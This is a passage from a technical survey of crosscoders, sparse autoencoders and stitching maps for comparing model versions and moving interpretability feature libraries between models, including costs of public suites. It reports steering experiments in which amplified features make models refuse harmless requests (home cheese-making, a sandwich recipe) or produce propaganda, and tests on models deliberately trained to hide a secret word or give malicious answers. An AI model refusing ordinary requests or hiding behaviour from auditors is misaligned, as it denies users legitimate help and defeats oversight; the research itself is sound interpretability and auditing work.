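In complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak decoder vector. Suppose a concept has strength 1 in the chat model and 0.3 in the base model, and its latent fires at strength 1. For each model, training minimises (s − x)² + λx, where s is the true strength and x is the length of the decoder vector. The best length is s − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.6, the chat vector has length 0.7 and the base vector has length zero. R, the chat model's share of the combined length, rises from its true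 value of 0.77 to 1, so the concept looks new to the chat model. The base model's part of the concept ends up in the reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a base-only latent and a chat-only latent. A shared latent that fires at strength α and has two decoder vectors of length 1 adds 2α to the L1 penalty. Two separate latents that each fire at strength α and have one decoder vector of length 1 also add 2α, so the penalty is the same for both solutions. If the concept is also active in only the base model on some text and only the chat model on other text, an accurate description needs three latents (one shared and one for each model), while the split version needs two. A dictionary with few latents to spare therefore favours the split.

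To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues developed a test called latent scaling. They take a chat-only latent's contribution to the chat model and find the multiple of it, β, that best fits the base model's activations. They do the same for the chat model and divide:

ν = β_base / β_chat

A value near 0 means the latent really is specific to the chat model, and a value near 1 means it is equally present in both models. The test is then repeated separately on the reconstruction error and the reconstruction. If the concept appears in the base model's reconstruction error, the cause is shrinkage. If it appears in the reconstruction, other latents already represent it, which indicates decoupling. A latent passes if its ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction.

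They applied the test to the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using crosscoders with 73,728 latents and about 100 active per token. One used the L1 penalty. The other used BatchTopK, which keeps the strongest activations across a whole batch of tokens, so the number per token can vary around an average of k. They called a latent model-specific if one decoder vector was at most a fifth as long as the other, and shared if the shorter was at least four-fifths as long:

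| Latents | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only that passed the test | 1,044 | 133 |

Two-thirds of the L1 crosscoder's apparently new latents failed. BatchTopK does better because it doesn't penalise the length of decoder vectors, and because one shared latent uses less of the activation budget than two separate ones. The L1 crosscoder looks more productive in the last row only because fewer BatchTopK latents meet the strict rule on length. When Minder and colleagues instead took the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest relative norms, more of them passed than in the L1 crosscoder at every ratio cutoff they used.

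They found the same pattern in two Llama models, and the same faults in an L1 crosscoder that other researchers had trained on Gemma. The Claude 3 Sonnet crosscoder also used the L1 penalty, so its thousands of model-specific latents probably include many that represent concepts both models share. Decoupling creates base-only and chat-only latents in pairs, which might also explain why Mishra-Sharma and colleagues kept finding nearly equal numbers of each.

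The chat-only latents found with BatchTopK had clear meanings. Some fired when a user stated something false, others when a user asked about the model's own feelings, and several responded to different reasons for refusing a request. Strengthening a latent for harmful requests made the chat model say it could not explain how to make cheese at home, though it then gave some general information.

Even a latent that passes the test may not represent a new concept. In the L1 crosscoder, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of one base-only and one chat-only latent whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. In about 60% of these pairs, the two latents fired mostly on different text, so the two models seem to have the same direction but use it in different situations. This change resembles feature drift in a fixed dictionary, and a crosscoder can't distinguish it from a concept that fine-tuning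 created.

### How much of the change a crosscoder captures

Minder and colleagues also measured how much of the difference in behaviour between the base and chat models their latents explain. They added the chat decoder vectors of selected latents to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting predictions with the chat model's normal predictions using KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

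Across whole answers, using all the latents closed 59% of the gap. Patching in what the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct closed slightly more, so the dictionary misses a lot that matters. Near the start of an answer, the latents closed 78% of the gap, and the unreconstructed part closed less than half as much. Much of the chat model's behaviour there seems to depend on the markers that separate conversation turns, and 40% of the chat-only latents fired mainly on those markers.

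In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) used a simpler method and trained an ordinary SAE on the difference h_chat − h_base. This SAE closed 88% of the gap, compared with 60% for the crosscoder, and a version with only 2,304 latents closed 82%. It is probably the better choice for someone who only wants to know what changed. But it has no latents for what stayed the same, so it can't link an old library to the new model.

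BatchTopK crosscoders still favour shared latents. A latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, will beat one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. This is a particular problem after narrow fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour a lot while barely changing its activations. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore added a term to the loss:

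‖(h_tuned − h_base) − (D_tuned − D_base) z‖²

This term treats the shared latents as zero, so only the other latents can explain the difference between the models. Kassem and colleagues also had each model answer 100,000 prompts, then ran both models on all the answers to bring out how the models differ.

They tested this on ten models that researchers had deliberately given an unusual behaviour, such as believing a false fact, hiding a secret word, or giving malicious answers after training on bad advice. For each model, they steered with the three latents whose decoder vectors were most one-sided. This reliably changed the relevant behaviour, whereas earlier crosscoders yielded no latents with comparable effects. However, they knew what each model had learned, which made relevant latents much easier to recognise than in an audit of an unfamiliar model. Most runs also included the fine-tuning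 data, though leaving it out made little difference.

### Models with different architectures

A crosscoder can be trained on two models of different widths because each model has its own encoder and decoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to apply one to models with different architectures. They compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B. The models in each pair split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to align corresponding tokens.

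The dictionary was divided in advance into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A latent reserved for A has no decoder vector for B, so B's reconstruction error doesn't affect it. This removes the pressure to become shared, but it also makes the decoder-norm test uninformative, because every reserved latent passes by design.

On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, this design recovered more of the concepts unique to one model than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. However, more of the latents it assigned to a single model represented shared concepts or nothing recognisable. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this acceptable in a safety audit, where missing a real difference is worse than checking a false one.

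In the real models, they found these features among the reserved latents:

- **Qwen3-8B:** agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, plus narrower features for Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad
- **Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:** American exceptionalism
- **GPT-OSS-20B:** refusing requests on copyright grounds, and identifying itself as ChatGPT
- **The DeepSeek model:** agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions

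Steering confirmed that these features affect behaviour. Weakening the party feature made Qwen answer a question about Tiananmen Square that it normally refuses, and strengthening it made Qwen produce propaganda. Strengthening the copyright feature made GPT-OSS-20B refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. The researchers had not known about this refusal mechanism, so it is better evidence than the political features, which earlier work had led them to expect.

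To check whether a feature was exclusive to one model, they used a stitching map, trained separately from the crosscoder, to translate its direction into the other model. They then steered both models and had Claude Opus 4.1 rate how similar the effects were. All the main features got the highest possible score for exclusivity. But the map was trained to minimise average error, so it might translate a rare direction badly even if the other model has an equivalent. An exclusive feature also doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. Llama may encode the party's positions without having a single direction that steers its output toward them.

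Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the shared latents too, by using them to transfer a sycophancy steering vector from Llama to Qwen. They had found the vector in Llama without the crosscoder. They picked the shared latents whose Llama decoder vectors were most similar to the steering vector, then averaged those latents' Qwen decoder vectors, weighted by that similarity. The new vector made Qwen flatter users in much the same way, even though no single latent in the dictionary had a cosine similarity above 0.38 with the original vector. This suggests that a library's steering vectors could be transferred to a different architecture, at least for broad traits.

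Most of the reserved latents corresponded to no meaningful difference in behaviour. The researchers therefore recommend using the method to find candidates, which people then have to test.

### Feature histories during pretraining

A crosscoder can also compare checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Each latent then has one decoder vector per checkpoint. If the lengths of these vectors at three successive checkpoints are 0, 0.2 and 1, the feature probably formed late, whereas if they are 1, 0.9 and 0.1, it has mostly disappeared. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders this way to follow features that earlier work had mostly studied in finished models.

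*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trains crosscoders on pairs and triplets of Pythia checkpoints, including those taken after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of pretraining. It measures each latent's decoder lengths and its effect on the model's performance at each checkpoint. One latent detects the word fragment "-ans", as in "vans". The share of its total effect that came from each of the three checkpoints fell from 0.53 to 0.33 to 0.15. In general, features for spelling and other low-level patterns faded, while features for grammar appeared and grew stronger.

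This suggests that feature library entries from an early checkpoint could go out of date during pretraining, and that entries for spelling are the most likely to do so. Checkpoints that are far apart are harder to compare. They produced more dead latents, and replacing the activations with reconstructions raised the next-token loss by about 0.35, compared with under 0.2 in most cases. If the crosscoder uses an L1 penalty, shrinkage could also distort these histories by making a feature that is weak at an early checkpoint look absent.

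### How crosscoders vary between seeds

The features a crosscoder learns, like those an SAE learns, seem to depend on the training seed. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their Llama–Qwen crosscoder with three seeds. The broad party feature appeared in all three runs, but the American exceptionalism feature and the narrower Chinese political features each appeared in only two. Reserving fewer latents also made the crosscoder miss some of the narrower features.

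Three runs are too few for a precise estimate. The researchers also chose these features for their clear meanings and strong effects, so ordinary latents may well be less repeatable.

*Crosscoding Through Time* reports that reconstruction was consistent across three seeds, but that is weak evidence that the features were the same. Matching the latents of two crosscoders trained with different seeds, using both of each latent's decoder vectors, would give the fraction of latents that recur, which could be compared with the fractions for SAEs. It would also show whether model-specific latents, which matter most for finding changes, recur less often than latents shared by both models.

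### Carrying old labels to a new version

If a crosscoder latent is shared and its two decoder vectors point the same way, a label written for the old model is a reasonable first guess for the new one. But the labels in an existing library describe the latents of an old SAE, not the crosscoder's. Reusing them requires first matching the SAE's decoder vectors to the crosscoder's vectors for the old model, which brings back the problem of comparing separately trained dictionaries.

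Most of the old labels could be lost. Suppose 42% of the old latents have a match, as in Paulo and Belrose's comparison of two seeds, and 85% of those matches are shared latents, roughly the proportion in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma. Only about 36% of the old labels would then carry over. These figures come from different models and methods, so the true share could be quite different.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoid the matching step by fine-tuning the old SAE along with the model. Each latent keeps its number, so researchers can see how far its direction has moved and can carry over its old label, though the label still needs checking.

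A monitor that used a crosscoder as its library would also have to run the old model alongside the new one on every message, because the crosscoder's encoder needs activations from both. Each latent has a single activation for the pair, so if a fraud latent would fire in the old model but not in the new one, the crosscoder's output doesn't show which model was responsible. Dumas and colleagues mention a variant, the tied crosscoder, that lets a latent have different strengths in the two models.

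The developer must also train a new crosscoder for each new version and keep the old model runnable to produce the paired activations. For Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues needed about 8 hours on one H100 GPU to collect the activations from each model and 10 hours on an A100 to train each crosscoder. A second crosscoder, trained on versions two and three, would not share its latents with the one for versions one and two, so carrying a label across both updates would mean matching dictionaries again. Training one crosscoder on all three versions would avoid this, but the developer would have to train a new one from scratch when a fourth version arrived.

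## Carrying features to a separately trained model

When a developer pretrains a new model from scratch, an old dictionary's vectors don't represent the same concepts in it, even if both models have learned those concepts. Suppose model A has two-dimensional activations and represents French text along the first axis and code along the second. Model B learns the same concepts but swaps the axes. An SAE trained on A would reconstruct B's activations perfectly, but its French latent would fire on code and its code latent on French.

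We could rotate a model's whole residual stream, and every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing the model's outputs, apart from some complications in the normalisation layers. Two training runs can therefore end up with unrelated axes, and the models often differ in width too.

A library can move to a separately trained model only if its concepts recur there and there is a workable way to map the old vectors to the new model's vectors for those concepts. Recurrence alone is not enough, because both models could have a feature for French text without any simple map linking their activations.

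### Whether the same features recur

Researchers can't compare directions across models, but they can compare when features fire. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on every layer of Pythia-160M and of a similarly sized Mamba model, which uses a different architecture from the transformer. They ran both models on the same million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they found the Mamba latent whose activations had the highest correlation with it. They then repeated the comparison with smaller changes:

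| Pythia-160M SAEs compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| SAEs with a new seed, on the same model | 0.81 |
| SAEs on a Pythia pretrained with a new seed | 0.76 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.74 |

Retraining the SAE lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.81. Pretraining the model again lowers it by only another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by 0.02. Much of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from the SAEs.

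These averages may be somewhat too high because some latents could match by chance. Each Pythia latent had about 590,000 possible matches across Mamba's 24 layers, and a latent that fires on only one of the million tokens would correlate perfectly with any other latent that fires only on that token. Wang and colleagues also compared individual neurons and found almost no similarity, but neurons are rarely inactive, so that comparison doesn't show how often sparse latents match by chance. SAEs trained on a model with random weights would be a better control.

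Simple features matched best. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly fired on single tokens, such as a particular word ending or punctuation mark, while more abstract features usually had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8. Complexity, as rated by GPT-4o, was more closely linked to poor matching between two models than between two SAEs on one model. Changing the model therefore seems to affect complex features more than retraining the SAE does. But correlation may understate how well complex features match, because two sarcasm features could fire on the same passages with different strengths and still fit the same label.

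In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether matched features are also arranged similarly. For example, if "king" and "queen" have similar directions in one model, their counterparts in another model should too. They paired features by activation correlation, then compared the two sets of decoder vectors with measures that ignore rotation. SVCCA finds the main directions in each set and measures how well linear combinations of them correlate. RSA compares the distances between features in one model with the distances between their counterparts in the other.

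For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 when the researchers paired the same features at random. The RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairing gave nearly zero. The arrangements of features in the two models are clearly related, but the distances between features agree much less than the main directions do.

The scores cover only a minority of features, because Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that fired mostly on punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their top five tokens, and pairs that shared a partner. This left 10% to 30% of the pairs, and only 7% in a comparison of Llama 3 8B Instruct with Llama 3.1 8B, where SVCCA fell to 0.3. Features that fired together were also not always arranged similarly. A set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 could have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

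The same study also compared Gemma 1 2B with its successor, Gemma 2 2B, which is close to the situation of someone who has a library of features for one model and wants to use it on the next version. Groups of features for emotions, time and people's roles were arranged much more similarly in the two models than chance would predict. Features for countries had a similarity score of 0.39, against a chance level of 0.17, but with only 21 features the difference was not statistically significant.

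Wang and colleagues used only one extra pretraining seed. *PolyPythias* (2025) allows a larger test because it adds 45 training runs to the Pythia models, for a total of ten seeds at each of five sizes. Training SAEs on all ten models of one size would show whether some features reappear in nearly every model, as some do in nearly every SAE.

Anyone running this test should check what each seed changed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that one group of these runs, the "weight-seed" checkpoints, did not vary the starting weights or data order, so its researchers pretrained their own versions of Pythia-160M. They also reran the original twice with its own seed. The reruns differed much more than one might expect, partly because one of them used a higher learning rate in the second half of training. So reusing a seed for the next model does not reliably keep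 its axes the same.

Circuits can also recur across models, though not always in every detail. Transformer language models use induction circuits to continue repeated patterns, such as predicting "Potter" after "Harry" if the full name appeared earlier. Wang and colleagues found a circuit with much the same structure in Mamba, but Mamba often stores information about a token one position later than the token. A researcher could use a description of the transformer circuit to look for its counterpart in Mamba, but could not rely on it for the exact token positions.

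### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest argument that models share concepts. It proposes that as models improve, their representations converge on one statistical model of reality. The main evidence is that as vision and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same items as similar, even though the vision models process images and the language models process captions.

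*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that width and depth make larger models look more similar than they are. With a fixed number of samples, wider models score higher on many similarity measures even if their activations are unrelated. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair.

To correct for this, they shuffle which image goes with which caption, recompute the best score over all layers, and repeat this many times. The level that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time becomes the new zero:

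calibrated score = (score − threshold) / (1 − threshold)

A raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 becomes 0.20, for example, and anything below the threshold becomes zero.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions. One measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares all the similarities between samples at once. Calibration reduced the correlation between its scores and the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with model size. Another measure, mutual nearest neighbours, counts how many of each sample's ten closest neighbours are the same in both models. Its correlation with ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other, but not on the distances between them or on the overall geometry.

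*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this contrast between local and global agreement is misleading, because the local measure ignores distances and the global ones depend on them. The researchers built a global measure that also ignores distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all the samples into one network, then counts how many links two models share. Agreement on these links also grew with model ability after calibration. Agreement on both links and neighbours weakened when the researchers required the distances to match as well.

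Vision and language models also agree only coarsely on which samples are similar. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that a vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours in a set of 1,024 samples, but only 0.8% in a set of 15 million. In the larger set, the nearest neighbour of a car might be a car in the same pose for the vision model and a caption about the same make of car for the language model. Agreement rose with language ability, but this growth levelled off for recent models.

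This result matters less for a feature library, which would normally move between two language models. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between models of the same modality stayed stable as the number of samples grew.

None of these measures directly tests whether a dictionary can transfer between models, which requires fitting a map between their activations and checking which features it carries over. If B's activations were A's with one axis stretched to twice its length, distances would differ between the two models, but a matrix could undo the stretch exactly. Conversely, a curved surface can have the same neighbours for every point as a flat one and still have no good linear map to it.

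### Fitting a map and moving an SAE

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved SAEs from smaller models to larger ones in the same family. The method has four steps:

1. Choose a layer in the smaller model A, and find the layer in the larger model B whose activations correlate best with it.
2. Run both models on the same text and fit two affine stitching maps between those layers, h_B ≈ M_up h_A + c_up and h_A ≈ M_down h_B + c_down. Training reduces the squared error of both maps and penalises them if they fail to undo each other.
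3. Use the maps to rewrite the SAE's weights for B.
4. Continue training the rewritten SAE on B's activations.

The third step needs no training. In effect, the new SAE takes an activation from B into A's space, applies the old SAE there and brings the result back. Because the maps are affine, they merge into the SAE's own weights:

W_enc′ = W_enc M_down  and  b_enc′ = W_enc c_down + b_enc

W_dec′ = M_up W_dec  and  b_dec′ = M_up b_dec + c_up

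The moved SAE has as many latents as the original, in the same order, but its vectors now have B's width.

To test the maps, the researchers started the computation in one model, mapped the activations across and let the other model finish. They also sent B's activations down to A's space and back before letting B finish. The next-token losses were:

| Models (A and B) | A alone | B alone | Start in A, finish in B | Start in B, finish in A | B to A's space and back |
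|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 | 2.66 |

The GPT-2 maps work well, but starting in Gemma 2 2B and finishing in 9B gives worse predictions than either model gives alone. The last column is the most relevant to a moved SAE, which sends B's activations on the same round trip. For Gemma, the round trip raises the loss by 0.30, compared with 0.92 for starting in the smaller model. Mapping the larger model's activations into a narrower space and back therefore does less damage than replacing them with an estimate from the smaller model.

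Without further training, the moved SAEs were better than random ones but clearly worse than SAEs trained on the larger model. In the Gemma pair, the fraction of variance unexplained doubled from 0.21 to 0.42. One reason is that the moved decoder vectors can span no more dimensions than the smaller model has. Gemma 2 2B has 2,304 dimensions and Gemma 2 9B has 3,584, so the moved vectors leave at least 1,280 dimensions uncovered.

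A moved SAE was much more useful as a starting point. On Pythia-160M, training it further reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% less computation than training from random weights. This comparison includes the computation for fitting the maps but not for running the models to collect activations, and it applies only if the smaller model's SAE has already been trained. For small dictionaries, fitting the maps could take more computation than it saved.

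The moved latents also stayed closer to their starting directions than latents that began at random. This could matter more to a library's owner than the computation saved. Latent 500 in the new dictionary starts as a translation of latent 500 in the old one, so it can keep its old label until someone rescores it.

### Moving probes and steering vectors

A single vector can move without the rest of the dictionary, but probes and steering vectors need different maps. A steering vector δ is a change in A's activations, so it moves forward as M_up δ, and the constant c_up cancels out. A probe w instead turns an activation into a score, w · h_A. To apply it to B, we replace h_A with its estimate from h_B:

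w · (M_down h_B + c_down) = (M_downᵀ w) · h_B + constant

The probe for B is therefore M_downᵀ w. The SAE formulas above map encoder vectors the same way as probes, and decoder vectors the same way as steering vectors.

Chen and colleagues tested probes on eight classification tasks. A probe trained on all the activations of Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M, without retraining, as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Probes built from small sets of SAE latents beat random latents on most tasks when moved to Pythia-160M, and retraining them there almost closed the remaining gap.

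Steering was less reliable. The researchers took vectors that make a model answer in a particular language and moved them between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The moved vectors worked on average, but the results split into two groups. For some languages they worked almost as well as the target model's own vectors, and for others they barely worked. They tended to work better for more common languages. Vectors for following formatting instructions gave weaker results.

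Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found a similar gap between models from three families (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B). They fitted linear maps on neutral text and used them to move directions for truthfulness and sentiment. To compare steering vectors fairly, they adjusted each one's strength until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount.

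Probes moved to a separately trained model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of that model's own probes. For example, if the model's own probe ranked a true answer above a false one 90% of the time, a moved probe that kept 85% of the margin above chance would do so 84% of the time. Moved steering vectors kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons. This difference is not conclusive, because nine of the 12 comparisons were too uncertain to classify under the rules the researchers had set in advance.

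If SAE latents behave the same way, a latent transferred to another model will often work better for detecting a concept than for steering. Someone maintaining a library of latents could then trust its monitors sooner than its steering vectors, but would still have to set a new alarm threshold for each monitor.

### Which features move badly

Chen and colleagues studied which kinds of SAE features transfer to a separately trained model. They had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content, such as turning "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" into "John fostered cats, dogs, and fish". They called a feature structural if it fired on every version (such as one for the last comma in a list) and semantic if it fired on only some (such as one for food).

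They then estimated how much each feature contributed to the next-token prediction in the original model and in the larger one, and measured the correlation between the two estimates. In the GPT-2 pair, structural features mostly transferred fairly well, while semantic features tended to transfer either very well or very badly. The researchers suggest that larger models may use many of their extra dimensions for more specific meanings, while grammar and other basic language features stay similar.

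The sorting is rough, since a rewrite can accidentally keep some of the original meaning. But the result fits Wang and colleagues' finding that simple features match best between models. Features for deception or dangerous knowledge depend on meaning, so they belong to the group whose behaviour in another model is hardest to predict.

A feature moved to another model can also gain a new role. One feature in GPT-2 small switched off a later attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. After the move to GPT-2 medium, it still switched off one head but also helped switch on another, which a circuit description from GPT-2 small would have missed.

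### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can also train one dictionary on several models from the start, rather than moving a finished one between them. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) introduced such a method for vision models. For each batch, the method picks one model at random and encodes its activations into latents. A separate decoder for each model is then trained to reconstruct that model's own activations from those latents. Unlike an ordinary crosscoder, the trained autoencoder can encode activations from one model alone.

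In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to language models with different tokenizers. They trained one dictionary on Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 models with about a billion parameters each. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but a given latent number is meant to represent the same concept in all four. In half of the training steps, training selects the 128 active latents using all four models jointly. In the rest, it uses only one model, which prepares the dictionary for use with a single model.

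The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average when used with one model at a time, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs. Ognev and colleagues then froze the latents' assigned meanings and trained encoders and decoders for models not used in the original training. Qwen3.5-2B, which has a partly different architecture, reached 97% of the explained variance of its own SAE. Hunyuan-1.8B, from another developer, matched its own SAE. A simple linear map into one of the original models did much worse, reaching 67% for Qwen3.5-2B.

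The new model's encoder and decoder together have as many weights as an ordinary SAE, so sharing mainly reduces the labelling work. Labels that were clear in at least one of the four original models scored 0.85 out of 1 for clarity across all four. Only 17% of latents had such a label, but separate SAEs also had few clear labels under the same procedure, so sharing doesn't seem to cause the low coverage.

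The latents' effects agreed less across models than the concepts their labels describe. Scores for how strongly each latent influences a model's output had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Strengthening the same latent often pushed all the models towards the same concept, but steering never worked with latents that detect single tokens.

Training itself produces some of the agreement, because it rewards the models for choosing the same latents and for reconstructing one another's activations. Labels are better evidence because training didn't use them. Ognev and colleagues also found nearly identical explained variance across three training seeds, but that is again weak evidence that the features were the same.

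In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) trained small encoders and decoders that translate activations between each of four models and a common space of 3,072 dimensions. They then froze the space and connected OLMo-2-7B to it. Probes trained on the first four models worked on OLMo without adjustment, with an average AUROC of 0.959, compared with 0.966 on the original models. Only the social bias probe did much worse on OLMo, scoring 0.853 compared with at least 0.956 on each of the original models.

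They also trained a single SAE with 32,768 latents in the common space. Given the same text, any two of the original models shared about 24 of their 32 active latents. OLMo shared as many with each of them, even though the SAE had not been trained on OLMo's activations. They successfully added ten more models, with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, to the space.

But the common space preserved the text's content better than the model's character. When the researchers passed an activation from Llama into the upper layers of Qwen, the combined model's output identified it as Qwen. When they passed one from Qwen into the upper layers of Llama, the output denied that it was an AI model, as Llama's own output had. A shared dictionary at a middle layer might therefore describe what a text is about in every model, but miss differences in how each model responds to it.

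### Limits on what a moved dictionary can cover

Some models can't join a shared space. Before training, Kim and colleagues fitted a linear map from each candidate model to Llama 3.2 3B and tested whether it could pick out the matching text among 4,096 options. The map succeeded at least 90% of the time for the models they kept and at most 5% of the time for those they rejected. Their good results therefore apply only to models that passed this test. Because the gap is so wide, a library's owner could quickly find out whether a new model is a realistic target.

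A good average fit may also hide failures on rare concepts. Kim and colleagues fitted their map for OLMo on 100,000 text positions, and retrieval accuracy stopped improving after 10,000. A feature that fires once in a million tokens has about a 90% chance of being absent from the larger sample. The map may still carry that feature correctly if its direction is a combination of the directions of more common features, but the fitting process does not check this. Adding text that triggers the rare features people care about would be a simple precaution.

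A common space fixed today would also lose more information as models become wider. OLMo's 4,096-dimensional activations kept only 73% of their variance after being mapped into the 3,072-dimensional common space and back. The four narrower models kept at least 97% when the researchers left each out in turn and connected it later.

All of these tests used fairly small models, with at most 14.8 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues stayed within model families that share a tokenizer and training data. The later studies crossed families, but they fitted their maps on web pages, instructions, code and short mathematics problems rather than the long chains of reasoning that many current models produce. They also compared models of broadly similar ability, so they don't show whether a dictionary from a weak model would still be useful on a frontier model.

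The hardest case is a concept that only the stronger model has. As with a concept added by fine-tuning, the old dictionary has no latent for it, and fitting a better map can't add one.

Researchers could look for such concepts by training a second, smaller dictionary on whatever the moved dictionary fails to reconstruct. This might find a concept that lies in a new direction, but it would probably miss one that the new model represents by combining old directions, because the moved dictionary would already reconstruct that concept's activations well.

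## What rebuilding costs and whether a library built now is worth having

Training a new dictionary on a new model avoids the problems of moving an old one, and the new dictionary can include concepts the old model lacked. Whether an old library is worth keeping therefore depends on what a new one costs and whether the old one contains anything a new one couldn't.

### The cost of the large public suites

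*Gemma Scope* gives the most detailed account of the computation and storage required. The main release contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, or over 2,000 SAEs counting versions with different sparsity. Google DeepMind trained each one on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The project used more than 20% as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3, and its saved activations filled about 20 pebibytes (22,500 terabytes) of disk space.

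Training a single dictionary takes much less compute. Training an SAE with 131,000 latents took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations on eight TPUv3 chips, an older Google design. At that speed, training on 8 billion tokens takes about 24 hours.

Running the model can take more computation than training the SAE. By the usual rules of thumb, running a network takes two operations per weight per token, and training it takes six. Gemma 2 9B would then need about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations to process 8 billion tokens. An SAE with 131,000 latents has about 940 million weights and would need about 4.5 × 10¹⁹ operations to train on those activations. But one pass through the model produces activations for every layer, so saving them lets many SAEs be trained without running the model again. Google DeepMind calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times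 cheaper than regenerating them.

For a much larger model, most of the cost of building a single dictionary is probably the cost of running the model. If so, reusing an old dictionary saves money mainly because the model has to process less new text.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement of the dictionaries for Gemma 3, reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, nearly five times as much as the previous suite. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the new suite also includes dictionaries that span several layers. Without special code, the computation for these grows with the square of the number of layers.

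*Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the developers of the Qwen models, provides two SAEs for every layer of seven models, or 544 in all. Their sizes imply a total of about 37 million latents and 250 billion weights.

| Suite | Models | Places in each layer | SAE weights in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and a few layers of 27B | three | hundreds of billions |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, 270M to 27B, base and chat | three, plus multi-layer dictionaries | over 1 trillion |
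| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, 1.7B to 35B | one | about 250 billion |

These suites cover so many layers and settings because their publishers don't know what other researchers will want to study. A team with one question about one model may need only one SAE, and perhaps much less training text. Ghosh and colleagues compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. Replacing the model's activations with reconstructions from the 25 and 50 million token SAEs hurt its predictions only slightly more than using reconstructions from the 500 million token SAE. Even in the SAE trained on 5 million tokens, single latents detected known concepts about as well as those in the SAE trained on 500 million.

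The features needed more data. For one type of SAE on Gemma 2 2B, only 29% of the features learned from 50 million tokens had a strict match in the SAE trained on 500 million. An SAE trained on less data may therefore be good enough for a single study but a poor basis for a library meant for years of use. The amount of computation saved is also uncertain, because the experiment kept a random fraction of the model's activations and discarded the rest. To save the computation of producing them, a team would have to run the model on less text, which would give a less varied sample.

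### The cost of labels

The price of automatic labelling depends on how much text the labelling model reads. Suppose that for each latent it reads 24 passages to write a label and 14 more to score it, with 130 tokens in each passage. That is about 5,000 tokens per latent, or about 180 billion for a library the size of Qwen-Scope. Labelling the whole library would cost about $18,000 at an assumed price of $0.10 per million tokens, or about $180,000 at $1 per million. These figures are illustrative and leave out the cost of running the studied model to find the passages, but they suggest that a large developer could afford to relabel a library for each major model.

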